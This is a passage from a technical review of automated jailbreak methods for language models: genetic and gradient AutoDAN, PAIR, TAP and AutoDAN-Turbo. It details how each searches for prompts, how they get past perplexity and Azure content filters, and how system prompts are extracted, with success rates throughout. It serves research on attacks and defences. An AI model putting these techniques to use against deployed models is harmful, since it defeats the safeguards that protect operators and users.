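Liu and colleagues call the version described so far AutoDAN-GA. Their main version, AutoDAN-HGA, adds a search over individual words. The H stands for "hierarchical", because the algorithm treats a prompt as a set of sentences and each sentence as a set of words.

The algorithm scores each word, except proper nouns and very common words, by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it. Because fitness can fluctuate between rounds, the algorithm then averages this figure with the word's previous score. For example, if "gather" appears in two prompts with fitness values of −1.0 and −1.4, its average this round is −1.2. If its previous score was −1.6, its new score is −1.4. Older rounds still count through the previous score, but their weight halves each round.

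The algorithm then uses the highest-scoring words (30 in the first version of the paper) to replace near-synonyms in other prompts. If "gather" is on the list, "We will meet by the lake" might become "We will gather by the lake".

When several words on the list could replace the same word, the algorithm chooses between them at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. The published pseudocode appears to favor the worse words by mistake. It divides each word's score by the total, but the scores are negative, so if two words score −3 and −1, the worse one (−3) is chosen three quarters of the time. The effect is probably small, because every word on the list has a fairly high score.

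A high score also doesn't prove that a word helps. Every word in a successful prompt gets the same credit, including words that are there only because the prompt inherited them from an ancestor. Averaging over many prompts reduces this problem when the prompts vary, but less so once most of them share an ancestor.

### Why the simpler version gets stuck

Crossover can only recombine sentences that are already in the population. Suppose every prompt has ten sentences and descends from the same two parents. Each position then has two possible sentences, so crossover can produce at most 1,024 different prompts. New sentences come only from mutation, which is rare.

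Replacing words changes the sentences, which gives crossover new material to work with. The main, hierarchical version does five rounds of word replacement for each round of crossover. In Liu and colleagues' plots, its loss keeps falling after the simpler version's levels off.

*Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026), which presents a later evolutionary attack, attributes such plateaus to fixed mutation rates. If the rate is too low, the population converges too early, and if it is too high, the search becomes close to random. The paper's attack adjusts the rate based on whether the search is making progress. This explanation fits AutoDAN-GA's mutation rate of 1%, but Liu and colleagues didn't test higher rates.

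Word replacement makes the prompts somewhat less fluent. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised their average perplexity from 40 to 54, probably because a near-synonym doesn't always fit the sentence around it.

### When the search stops

The search ends after 100 iterations, or earlier if the start of the model's answer contains none of 28 phrases that usually signal a refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It then returns the prompt with the highest fitness.

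This makes the search faster, since an easy request may need only a few rounds. But the search stops too early if an answer avoids all 28 phrases and is still useless or off topic. The list also includes words such as "illegal", so the search can continue after the model has answered the request but included a warning. Cheng and colleagues criticise this reliance on keywords and instead use a language model to check that the target model complied and that its answer is harmful.

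### Results on three open models

Liu and colleagues tested the method on all 520 AdvBench instructions, evolving a separate prompt for each. The target models were Vicuna-7B, Guanaco-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, with no system prompt for Llama-2. For comparison, they ran GCG for up to 1,000 iterations, stopping early based on the same kind of keyword check.

The table gives the share of answers without a refusal phrase, followed in parentheses by the average perplexity of the prompts according to GPT-2:

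| Method | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written DAN prompt | 34.2% (23) | 36.2% (23) | 2.3% (23) |
| GCG | 97.1% (1,532) | 98.1% (459) | 45.4% (1,028) |
| AutoDAN-GA | 97.3% (37) | 98.3% (39) | 56.2% (40) |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 97.7% (46) | 98.5% (39) | 60.8% (54) |

Every automated method succeeded almost every time on Vicuna and Guanaco, so it is hard to tell from those results which is stronger. AutoDAN's advantage over GCG comes from Llama-2, where its main version succeeded on 60.8% of requests and GCG on 45.4%.

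The difference in perplexity is much larger and holds for all three models. The evolved prompts are less predictable than the hand-written one, but still far closer to it than to GCG's suffixes. Since the search doesn't penalize perplexity, a longer run could produce even less natural text.

Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether each answer addressed the request. By this measure, the hierarchical version's success rate on Llama-2 rises to 65.6% and GCG's falls to 43.1%. The keyword check can miss successes because it treats an answer with a warning as a refusal. On Guanaco, however, GCG scores higher, at 97.5% against 93.7%. The simpler AutoDAN-GA also beats the hierarchical version on Vicuna and Guanaco.

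To test these two ways of judging answers, five people assessed Llama-2's answers to 50 GCG prompts and decided by majority vote whether each attack had succeeded. GPT-4's labels matched theirs on 90% of the answers, and the keyword check's matched on 76%. But GPT-4 labelled 24% of the answers as successes, while the people labelled 14%, so all five of GPT-4's disagreements were answers that it labelled as successes and the people did not. The keyword check's total was also 14%, because its errors in the two directions cancelled out. GPT-4 is therefore the better judge of individual answers here, but its totals may be too high.

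### Behind a perplexity filter

The researchers then put a perplexity filter in front of each model, with a threshold based on the AdvBench requests, as Jain and colleagues had done. Genetic AutoDAN's success rates did not change on the three models. GCG's fell from 97.1% to 39.2% on Vicuna, from 98.1% to 40.6% on Guanaco, and from 45.4% to zero on Llama-2.

GCG did better on Vicuna and Guanaco than Jain and colleagues' experiments would suggest, in which almost no suffix passed. Early stopping may explain this, because the search on a model that is easy to attack can end before GCG has replaced many of its initial exclamation marks.

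This test is fairly easy for genetic AutoDAN to pass. Long, flowing prose falls well below a perplexity threshold taken from short, abrupt requests, and scoring the whole prompt at once hides the occasional badly chosen synonym. Liu and colleagues did not report results for a windowed filter. NVIDIA's rule for long, unusually predictable text might also be better at detecting these prompts.

In a test of 100 requests, GPT-3.5 paraphrased each prompt before it was given to Vicuna. GCG's success rate dropped from 97% to 6%, because the paraphrase usually left out the gibberish. Genetic AutoDAN's dropped from 97% to 68%, so most of its prompts evidently don't depend on exact wording, at least on a model as easy to jailbreak as Vicuna.

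### Other models and other requests

Prompts evolved on Llama-2 also worked on 72.9% of requests with Vicuna and 73.1% with Guanaco, compared with 13.7% and 11.5% for GCG. Liu and colleagues suspect that meaningful prompts are less likely to overfit the model they were made on. But part of this transfer comes from the starting text, since the original DAN prompt already worked on about a third of requests with these two models.

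Transfer in the other direction was poor. Prompts evolved on Vicuna or Guanaco worked on only about 6% of requests with Llama-2.

The pattern was similar for OpenAI's models. Prompts evolved on Llama-2 worked on 65.8% of requests with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, compared with 16.5% for GCG, but on only 0.8% (four out of 520) with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Liu and colleagues respond that they designed the method mainly for testing models whose internals the tester can access, and did not set out to improve transfer.

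They also tried each prompt on the 20 requests that came after the one it was made for. The success rate was 81.0% on Vicuna and 79.4% on Guanaco, but only 28.1% on Llama-2, less than half the 60.8% for prompts used on the requests they were made for. Much of the success on Llama-2 therefore depends on fitting the prompt to a particular request. GCG's suffixes did worse in this test on all three models, with success rates of 30.6% on Vicuna, 35.4% on Guanaco and 12.9% on Llama-2.

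### Where the gains come from

To find out how much each part contributes, Liu and colleagues started with a basic genetic algorithm and added the parts one at a time:

| Version | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5, same prompts | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 45.4% | 16.5% | 922 |
| Basic genetic algorithm | 27.3% | 30.2% | 838 |
| + hand-written DAN start | 41.5% | 45.4% | 767 |
| + rewriting by GPT-4 | 56.2% | 61.9% | 723 |
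| + word search (hierarchy) | 60.8% | 65.8% | 715 |

On Llama-2, starting from a hand-written prompt adds 14.2 percentage points and rewriting by GPT-4 adds 14.6. The hierarchy, which Liu and colleagues present as their main technical contribution, adds only 4.6 points, or 24 more requests out of 520. They report a single figure for each version, and a difference this small could be due to chance. The gain is 7.1 points when GPT-4 judges success.

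The starting text matters a lot, but the original DAN prompt worked on only 2.3% of requests with Llama-2, so the search found most of the successes. The basic version also started from a simple jailbreak attempt, a text about as long as the DAN prompt that told the model to act as an assistant that responds to every query. The table therefore probably understates how much the method depends on human writing.

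*AutoRed* (2025) tested whether a person has to write the starting text. It started genetic AutoDAN from adversarial instructions written by a language model, and got success rates of 56.4% on Llama-2 and 97.6% on Vicuna. The paper describes this as an improvement, but its table lists slightly higher rates for the hand-written start, 60.8% and 97.7%. Those figures are identical to those Liu and colleagues published, so they may come from the original paper instead of a new run. If so, differences in set-up could explain the small gap. The result still suggests that a language model can write a good starting prompt.

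GPT-4 probably contributes mostly through the starting population, since it rarely rewrites anything later. In a separate test on 100 requests, Liu and colleagues found that AutoDAN-GA succeeded against Llama-2 51% of the time when the starting population came from GPT-4's rewrites, and 33% when they instead gave each word a 10% chance of being replaced with a random synonym. They also found GPT-4's versions more fluent, which makes sense, since the synonyms were chosen without considering context.

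Later work has given language models a larger role. In *Evolving Jailbreaks* (2026), a language model creates the starting population and carries out mutation and crossover. When combining two pieces of text, it can adjust them to fit together, whereas genetic AutoDAN just places their sentences side by side.

### Cost and system prompts

Liu and colleagues list computing time as a limitation. The full method averaged 715 seconds per request on one NVIDIA A100 GPU, compared with 922 seconds for GCG. At these rates, attacking one model with all 520 requests takes about 103 hours, compared with 133 for GCG. Adding GPT-4 made the search slightly faster despite the extra calls, because the search found a working prompt sooner and could stop. The averages therefore partly reflect success rates, and a model that resists the attack will take longer to attack.

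The paper also acknowledges a more serious limitation, which is that the method performs poorly on Llama-2 with a robust system prompt. The paper compares this to vanishing gradients, where the signal used to train a neural network becomes too weak to improve it.

Selection becomes almost random when the prompts' fitness values are nearly equal, because the selection formula depends only on the differences between them. With values of −20.00, −20.01 and −20.02, for example, each prompt has about a one-in-three chance of being selected. A low probability for the target opening doesn't cause this by itself, since values of −21, −22 and −23 give the same selection probabilities as −1, −2 and −3. A strong system prompt may cause it by making the model refuse so firmly that no rewording of the DAN prompt makes much difference.

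The 60.8% figure therefore applies to Llama-2 in a fairly vulnerable configuration. The method scored far lower on *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark meant to replace at least nine incompatible ways of testing such attacks.

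## Gradient AutoDAN: writing a readable suffix token by token

Gradient AutoDAN chooses each token of its suffix for how likely it makes the target opening and how naturally it reads. Jain and colleagues had already tried combining these two goals by adding a perplexity penalty to GCG, with poor results. Zhu and colleagues kept both goals but changed the order in which the search generates the text.

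### Writing from left to right

When a search edits a string of fixed length, each replacement has to fit the words on both sides. For example, if "stirring" consists of the tokens "stir" and "ring", GCG can't replace "stir" without leaving a "ring" that makes no sense.

The search adds tokens from left to right, so each new token only has to fit the words before it. A language model generates text in the same order, so its next-token probabilities directly measure how well a candidate fits. The disadvantage is that the search can't repair an early word that turns out to be a bad choice.

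### Shortlist and exact scoring

Let $c$ be everything before the new token, including the system prompt, the request and the suffix so far. Let $t$ be the target opening. For every token $x$ in the vocabulary, the inner loop of the algorithm first computes a rough score:

$$w_1\,g_x+\log p(x\mid c)$$

The gradient $g_x$ estimates how much $x$ would raise the log-probability of the target opening. The second term measures how naturally $x$ continues the text. The 512 tokens with the highest scores form a shortlist. (The published pseudocode has a minus sign in front of the gradient, which would favour tokens that hurt the attack. The equation in the text has the right sign.)

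The algorithm then tries each token on the shortlist and computes an exact score:

$$w_2\log p(t\mid c,x)+\log p(x\mid c)$$

The algorithm picks one token at random, with probabilities that rise steeply with this score, much as a chatbot samples its next word, so the suffixes vary between runs. To write one suffix for several requests, it averages the scores over the requests.

The method takes its two steps, a gradient-based shortlist followed by exact scoring, from AutoPrompt and GCG, and adds a readability term to the shortlist step. GCG with a perplexity penalty applies the penalty only during exact scoring, when the gradient may already have filled the shortlist with gibberish. The suffixes' perplexity rose above 100 when Zhu and colleagues removed the readability term from their shortlist step, and the success rate fell almost to zero when they removed the attack term from either step.

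### How the balance adapts

The number of natural next tokens varies with the position in a sentence. Hundreds of words would read naturally after "by", but nearly the only natural continuation of "by stir" is "ring". A good search should use the positions with many options to advance the attack and leave the others alone.

Simply adding the two terms achieves this. Suppose the choice is between tokens A and B, and the weighted attack term favours B by 3 points:

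| Position | Probability of A | Probability of B | A's lead in fluency | B's lead in attack | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many natural choices | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 3.00 | B |
| One natural choice | 0.95 | 0.0005 | 7.55 | 3.00 | A |

In the first row, the two tokens are about equally natural, so the attack term determines which is chosen. In the second, A is 1,900 times as likely as B, so the same attack advantage is too small to affect the choice.

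Zhu and colleagues set $w_2$ to 100 in most experiments. At that weight, B gains its 3 points by making the target opening only about 3% more probable, enough to offset being 20 times less natural than A. Much larger weights made the suffixes unreadable, and very small ones made the attack fail.

### When to move on to the next token

After choosing a token, the inner loop computes a new shortlist, because the gradient depends on which token currently fills the position. It stops when the highest-scoring token is one that already ranked first in an earlier round. The outer loop then appends the chosen token to the suffix, puts a random token in the next position and starts over. It stores the suffix as ordinary text and splits it into tokens again after each addition, so that the target model will read the same tokens that the search tested.

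Zhu and colleagues argue that the inner loop must end. They always include the current token among the candidates, so the best candidate can't be worse than it. If each round's best token is strictly better than the previous round's, no token can repeat, so the sequence of best tokens can't be longer than the vocabulary.

This argument has a small gap. The loop continues from a token drawn at random, which may not be the best one, so the best token can drop off the next shortlist and the next round's best may be worse. The loop still ends, because the vocabulary is finite and a token must eventually repeat. The gap should rarely matter at a weight of 100, where the draw nearly always picks the top candidate unless several are almost tied. Each token took about four rounds.

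On Vicuna-7B, the success rate usually peaked within 50 tokens, or about 200 rounds. Each round takes about as much computation as a GCG round on text of the same length, but rounds get slower as the suffix grows. At 100 to 150 tokens, they take twice as long as GCG's rounds on its 20-token suffix. GCG is also faster when training on many requests, because it can start with one and add the others gradually.

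In *COLD-Attack*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) re-tested both AutoDAN methods alongside their own attack. On an older GPU, gradient AutoDAN took 355 minutes per request on Vicuna, compared with 157 for GCG and 27 for genetic AutoDAN. They used eight gradient AutoDAN suffixes for each request, which may explain part of the difference.

### Behind a perplexity filter

For the main test, Zhu and colleagues trained each suffix on 25 AdvBench requests and tried it on the next 25. They averaged the results over five runs and counted an answer as a success if it didn't begin with a known refusal phrase.

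The filter used Vicuna-13B to compute the perplexity of the suffix alone, given the request before it. To set the threshold, the researchers scored over 20,000 ordinary prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations shared by users. They chose a threshold of 884, which flagged 10% of those prompts.

The table shows success rates behind the filter, with the rates without it in parentheses:

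| Model | Request alone | GCG | GCG with perplexity penalty | Gradient AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4% | 0% (96%) | 21% (87%) | 88% (88%) |
| Guanaco-7B | 28% | 0% (96%) | 70% (87%) | 89% (89%) |
| Pythia-12B | 84% | 0% (100%) | 79% (94%) | 96% (96%) |

The comparison is clearest on Vicuna, where plain GCG was the strongest attack without the filter but became useless once the filter was applied. The filter had no effect on gradient AutoDAN. The Pythia results are of little use for judging any of the attacks, because the model answered 84% of the harmful requests without a suffix.

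The filter was unusually favourable to the defender, since a real defender doesn't know where the request ends and the suffix begins. GCG would probably do somewhat better against a filter that scores the whole prompt.

### Could low perplexity give the attack away?

The suffixes written on Vicuna-7B had an average perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for the ordinary prompts, so they were far more predictable than what people normally type. This gap may be exaggerated, because the search favours tokens to which Vicuna-7B assigns high probability, and the filter scored the suffixes with a larger model from the same family. The suffix also follows a request that makes its words easier to predict, whereas an ordinary prompt has no text before it.

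Zhu and colleagues conclude that no perplexity filter can defend effectively against their method, because a filter would have to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%. But this applies only to filters that flag prompts above a perplexity threshold. The same figures imply that a filter flagging everything below that threshold would catch about two thirds of the successful attacks and fewer than 10% of ordinary prompts.

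They didn't test such a filter, and it would probably work less well in practice. Scoring the whole prompt would dilute the signal, and harmless text such as standard legal wording or a pasted list can also be very predictable. NVIDIA's rule for long, predictable text missed most jailbreaks. An attacker could also adapt easily, because making fluent text a little less predictable is much easier than making GCG's gibberish fluent enough to pass, and the gap between 12 and 126 leaves plenty of room. A lower limit might therefore catch this version of the attack without stopping the method in general.

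### Difficulties with Llama-2

Llama-2-7B-Chat was much harder to attack. With the usual weight of 100, suffixes trained on one request worked on 11% of new requests. Raising the weight to 150 increased this to 35%, compared with 12% for GCG. On the requests used for training, the two methods were about equal, at 31% and 33%. These figures are very uncertain, since GCG's average and spread match what one success in three runs would produce.

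The higher weight also made the suffixes less readable. Their perplexity averaged 769 but varied widely, so many would probably exceed the limit of 884 used in the Vicuna test. Training on several requests, which helped on Vicuna, made results on Llama-2 worse. The researchers suspected a fault in their own code.

Guo and colleagues got a much higher success rate on Llama-2. 92% of answers contained no refusal phrase, and GPT-4 classified 68% as successes. They picked the best response from eight suffixes, so these rates apply to an attacker who can try several times. With Llama-2's system prompt in place, the success rate as judged by GPT-4 fell to 18%.

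### Strategies that emerged without examples

Many of the suffixes that Zhu and colleagues found resemble jailbreaks that people had written by hand, even though the scores don't reward any particular way of persuading a model. Some move the request into another setting, such as a fictional world, a foreign language or computer code. Others add detailed demands about the answer, such as a particular format, a mixture of styles or quotations from a book that may not exist.

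The researchers connect these strategies to two explanations from earlier work on hand-written jailbreaks. Safety training may not cover requests in unusual settings, so the model fails to apply what it learned from plain ones. Detailed demands may also make the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse.

These explanations fit the examples, but the paper presents a selection and doesn't report how often each strategy appeared. Human writing also influenced the suffixes, because the readability term favours text to which Vicuna assigns high probability. Vicuna was trained on conversations that people had with ChatGPT, probably including some jailbreak attempts. The search may have rediscovered these strategies because they work, because Vicuna's training data contained similar text, or both.

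Guo and colleagues found mixed evidence that gradient AutoDAN's suffixes are more varied than the output of a genetic search, as Zhu and colleagues had expected. Gradient AutoDAN repeated fewer phrases than genetic AutoDAN on Vicuna and Guanaco, but more on Llama-2. On another measure, which compares each prompt with the rest of the set, gradient AutoDAN got the worst possible score on every model, as would happen if the same few suffixes were reused for many requests.

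### Extracting system prompts

A chatbot's system prompt often contains instructions that the company wants to keep private. To show that the method could do more than elicit harmful answers, Zhu and colleagues used it to extract these instructions. They dropped the harmful request and changed the target opening to the first 16 tokens of the system prompt. They trained the attack on 25 system prompts and tested it on 25 others, counting an attempt as successful when the answer closely matched the hidden text.

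The attack succeeded 95.6% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 77.8% on Vicuna-13B. Simply asking for the previous instructions worked 2% of the time.

The task was easier than it sounds, however. The researchers had started each system prompt with an instruction to keep the text secret, and in their published examples, this instruction is identical and fills the first 16 tokens. The search could therefore aim for one fixed phrase, which an attacker wouldn't normally know. The models did go on to repeat the rest of the prompt, which varied, so the result still supports the idea that a model tends to continue copying once it starts.

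### Transfer to other models

Both AutoDAN papers report that readable prompts transfer better than GCG's. For the gradient method, Zhu and colleagues wrote suffixes on Vicuna-7B alone and sent them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which has filters for harmful input and output. The table gives the share of attempts that survived each stage and all the stages before it:

| Stage | GCG | GCG with perplexity penalty | Gradient AutoDAN |
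|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's input filter | 90.0% | 85.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.7% | 12.2% | 66.1% |
| Output filter after GPT-3.5 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 29.4% |
| Output filter after GPT-4 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 28.9% |

Azure's input filter blocked gradient AutoDAN's prompts about twice as often as GCG's. Readable text may be easier for such a filter to classify. Gradient AutoDAN's advantage over GCG appears at the model itself, where GCG's success rate drops sharply.

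The refusal-phrase check overestimates these rates. Two of the researchers labelled a separate set of gradient AutoDAN answers and counted 56.8% as successes on GPT-3.5 and 10.5% on GPT-4.

Liu and colleagues found a similar gap for genetic AutoDAN. Prompts evolved on Vicuna worked on 70.8% of requests with GPT-3.5, compared with 7.3% for GCG, and on 70.6% with another open model, Guanaco, compared with 11.9%. Prompts evolved on Guanaco worked on 73.7% of requests with Vicuna, compared with 14.0% for GCG.

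To explain this, Liu and colleagues suggest that GCG overfits because gradients lead it to tokens that exploit peculiarities of one model, whereas meaningful text might exploit weaknesses that many models share. In support, they cite Zou and colleagues' finding that attacking several models together improves transfer and may also produce more meaningful suffixes. But attacking several models could cause both effects without readability contributing to transfer.

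### Whether readability is the cause

When Zhu and colleagues trained on a single request, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 100% on that request to 44% on new ones, while gradient AutoDAN's fell only to 78%. GCG's drop looks like overfitting to the single request. With 25 training requests, GCG did better than gradient AutoDAN on new requests, at 96% against 88%, so unreadable suffixes can generalise well if the search has enough examples. The single-request results also differed between models. On Guanaco, GCG with a perplexity penalty did about as well as gradient AutoDAN, and on Pythia, plain GCG did better.

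Later experiments with GCG also suggest that overfitting can occur independently of readability. *AnchorRep* tested suffixes made for individual requests on Mistral-7B against other requests. The less well-optimised suffixes worked on 71.3% of the other requests, while the better-optimised ones worked on 46.3%. This concerns transfer between requests, not between models, but AutoDAN's readability requirement may likewise help simply because it keeps the search from fitting the training case too closely. Other limits, such as stopping the search early, might help in the same way.

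GCG's suffixes had 20 tokens, gradient AutoDAN's were often longer, and genetic AutoDAN's prompts were many sentences long. Longer text has more room for instructions, but neither AutoDAN paper compares prompts of equal length.

The re-test by Guo and colleagues provides some evidence on this point, because their own attack writes readable suffixes of 20 tokens, the same length as GCG's. They sent prompts from four open models to GPT-3.5, using 50 requests. The table shows the success rate according to GPT-4, with the rate from a refusal-phrase check in parentheses:

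| Source model | GCG | COLD-Attack | Gradient AutoDAN | Genetic AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 16% (18%) | 16% (18%) | 34% (62%) | 40% (52%) |
| Guanaco | 10% (12%) | 26% (28%) | 18% (26%) | 60% (74%) |
| Llama-2 | 10% (14%) | 30% (30%) | 12% (30%) | 42% (70%) |
| Mistral | 10% (16%) | 32% (36%) | 26% (30%) | not tested |

COLD-Attack transferred better than GCG from three of the four models, so length can't easily explain the whole difference. But Guo and colleagues gave COLD-Attack an advantage over GCG by generating eight suffixes per request and having GPT-4 select the most successful. They also generated eight with gradient AutoDAN, but only one with GCG.

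The stricter judge greatly reduces gradient AutoDAN's lead over GCG. With suffixes from Llama-2, gradient AutoDAN succeeded on 12% of requests and GCG on 10%, a difference of one request. Genetic AutoDAN still has a large lead. Guo and colleagues found that both AutoDAN methods often led to off-topic answers, which a refusal-phrase check counts as successes.

Its human-written starting text could explain some of that lead. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, starting from the DAN prompt raised the basic genetic algorithm's transfer to GPT-3.5 by about 15 percentage points. The DAN prompt alone worked on only 0.4% of requests, so it helps the search but doesn't transfer well unmodified. Even without the DAN prompt, the basic algorithm transferred better than GCG, but it still started from readable, human-written text. Gradient AutoDAN has no starting text, so this explanation doesn't apply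 to it.

The instructions in a suffix may matter more than its readability. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) describes a method whose suffixes contain many words about the format of the answer, and gives this as one reason they transfer well. Gradient AutoDAN's suffixes often specify a format too. Such instructions mean much the same to any model that follows instructions, and a search for readable text may find them more often.

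### Evidence from later models

The 2023 tests used few models, and some were closely related, such as Vicuna and GPT-3.5. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the effect of this kind of relationship by training one open model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions, in three pairs of models. In each pair, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more likely to work on the model it had imitated.

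They also ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and sampled ten answers to each. A prompt was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the source model, as measured by the average score of its ten answers. This prediction was more reliable when the two models represented ordinary text in similar ways. A difference in strength could explain why AutoDAN beat GCG on the same pair of models, but similarity between the models can't. The success rates in the AutoDAN papers don't measure strength, because a prompt that barely works counts the same as one that works every time.

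Results for a commercial model also depend on its version and on the test. Liu and colleagues' prompts from Llama-2 almost never worked on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Guo and colleagues used the same attack and source model, also with a refusal-phrase check, and reported a 58% success rate on "GPT-4". They used a smaller set of requests, but a gap this large probably reflects different model versions or settings.

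Unreadable suffixes can transfer too. Meade and colleagues found that transfer between models was inconsistent, but that most suffixes made on models trained only on example answers also worked on new requests in five subject areas. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues examined why some GCG suffixes transfer and others don't in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025). They made 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models and measured their effect on the models' internal activity.

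Their analysis uses the refusal direction $v$, the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones. If $a$ is the state after a request alone and $a_s$ the state after the request plus a suffix, the push of the suffix is

$$\langle a,v\rangle-\langle a_s,v\rangle$$

A large push means the suffix has moved the model's state well away from refusal. On all four models, suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on requests they weren't made for. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one did little to predict whether a suffix would work on the new one.

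Adding the push to GCG's objective raised the average success rate on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, only from 1.4% to 2.1%. Suffixes made on this more resistant model worked better on Qwen-2.5-3B, an easier target, than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. Genetic AutoDAN's prompts had shown the same pattern between Llama-2 and Vicuna, which suggests that the source model's resistance affects transfer for both readable and unreadable attacks.

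## AutoDAN-Turbo and attacks written by language models

In genetic AutoDAN, a language model only helps with rewriting, and the search still depends on the target model's probabilities. Other researchers used language models for the whole process. One model writes a prompt, the target answers it, another model grades the answer, and the first model reads the result and writes a new prompt.

Attacks written by language models search over whole prompts. Earlier methods change the prompt only slightly at each step, but a language model can drop its approach after one refusal and try an unrelated one.

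AutoDAN-Turbo brought the AutoDAN name to attacks written by language models in 2024. Its authors include two of the four people who developed genetic AutoDAN. Two simpler attacks of this kind, PAIR and TAP, came earlier.

### PAIR and TAP

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) came out in October 2023, the same month as the first two AutoDAN methods. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, define the attacker's task as finding a prompt $P$ for which

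$$\mathrm{JUDGE}(P,R)=1,\qquad R\sim q_T(P)$$

Here $R$ is an answer sampled from the target model $T$, and the judge returns 1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The search has no target opening and ends only when the judge accepts the answer itself, so an answer that begins compliantly and then trails off shouldn't count as a success. However, the attack's quality is now limited by the judge's accuracy.

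In PAIR, the attacker model receives all its earlier prompts, the target's answers and the scores, while the target receives only the newest prompt. By default, PAIR runs 30 of these conversations in parallel with up to three attempts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries per request. Chao and colleagues found that many short conversations worked well, so starting a new conversation may often help more than revising the prompt again.

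With the open model Mixtral as the attacker, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests against Vicuna-13B, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama-2-7B-Chat and none against Claude 2. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took 24 queries on average. GCG succeeded on 56% of requests against Vicuna and 2% against Llama-2, using about 256,000 queries per request.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into a method called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). At each step, the attacker writes several variations of a prompt, and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, and then only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next step. PAIR amounts to following a single path through this tree.

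TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with GPT-4, using 28.8 queries on average, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. On GPT-4 Turbo, removing branching lowered the success rate from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the rate stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries.

Neither attack carries anything over from one request to the next. If TAP finds an approach that gets past a certain kind of refusal, it has to find it again on the next request.

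### Building a library of strategies

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three roles as PAIR, with an attacker, a target and a scorer that rates how far each answer fulfils the harmful request. It adds a memory in the form of a strategy library. A fourth model, the summarizer, compares attempts and writes descriptions of what seems to have worked, which go into the library.

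The library starts empty, so the attacker first writes prompts without any stored strategies to draw on, and the system logs each prompt, answer and score. The system then compares two attempts from the log. If the second scored higher, the system treats the change in the prompt as the cause and counts it as a strategy, which the summarizer names and briefly defines.

Any single pair is weak evidence for this inference. Two prompts usually differ in several ways, and the summarizer may attribute the higher score to the wrong difference, much as genetic AutoDAN credits every word in a successful prompt. In the first stage, the log also covers many different requests, so the second prompt may score higher only because its request was easier. The later stage avoids this second problem by comparing consecutive attempts at the same request.

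The system files each strategy under the answer that the weaker prompt received. It stores that answer as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that it can measure how similar two answers are. When the target refuses a new request, the system finds the most similar stored refusals and retrieves the strategies that followed them. It selects twice as many entries as it needs by similarity, then keeps the half with the largest gains in score.

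Suppose the model that refuses to give pancake recipes has just refused again, the library has five entries, and the system wants two:

| Entry | Similarity of the stored refusal | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 1 |
| B | 0.90 | 4 |
| C | 0.86 | 2 |
| D | 0.81 | 6 |
| E | 0.35 | 7 |

Entries A, B, C and D have the four most similar refusals, and of these, D and B have the largest gains. Entry E has the largest gain of all, but the system ignores it because its refusal is very different. Because D's gain is large, the attacker uses D alone. If the gains were only moderate, it would combine several strategies, and if they were small, it would avoid those strategies and look for a new one.

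All this assumes that similar refusals have similar causes. If a target refused everything in the same few words, every stored refusal would look equally relevant, and the system would have little basis for choosing among them.

### What the system learns

AutoDAN-Turbo stores everything it learns in the library, as text that a person can read and another model can use, and doesn't change any model's weights. Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies with Llama-2-7B-Chat, froze it and gave it to other attackers. With Llama-3-70B as the target, the success rate was 41.3% when Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the prompts and 58.8% when Llama-3-70B wrote them. Letting the library grow during the attack added a few strategies but raised the second figure only to 60.5%, so the choice of attacker mattered much more in this test.

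People can also add strategies by hand. Liu and colleagues added seven from published papers, which raised the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 88.5% to as much as 93.4%. Adding them worked better after the system had stopped finding new strategies than at the start, probably because it then had more of its own to combine them with.

### Fluency without a penalty

The search uses the scorer's rating instead of the target's probabilities, so it needs only the target's text output. One rating per answer provides much less information than the gradient GCG uses. But the attacker model also receives the answer as input, and it has already learned much about how people phrase and reframe requests.

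AutoDAN-Turbo has no perplexity term either, and it doesn't need one. A language model writes by choosing tokens that it considers probable, so another language model will usually find them probable too. If an attacker $q$ samples a long text and a filter scores it with a model $p$, the expected logarithm of the perplexity is

$$\mathbb{E}[\log \mathrm{PPL}_p]=h(q)+d(q,p)$$

where $h(q)$ is how unpredictable the attacker's text is to the attacker itself, averaged over tokens, and $d(q,p)$ is the extra surprise that comes from the difference between the two models. With values of 2 and 0.5, the perplexity would typically be about 12. A GCG suffix with a perplexity of 1,000 has a logarithm of 6.9. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker always took its most probable next token, which should make the text more predictable still.

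An attacker model can still produce high-perplexity text if it tries something like code or a rare language. Fluent text also does not guarantee a strong attack, since PAIR performed poorly when Boreiko and colleagues held several attacks to the same fluency limit.

### Results on HarmBench

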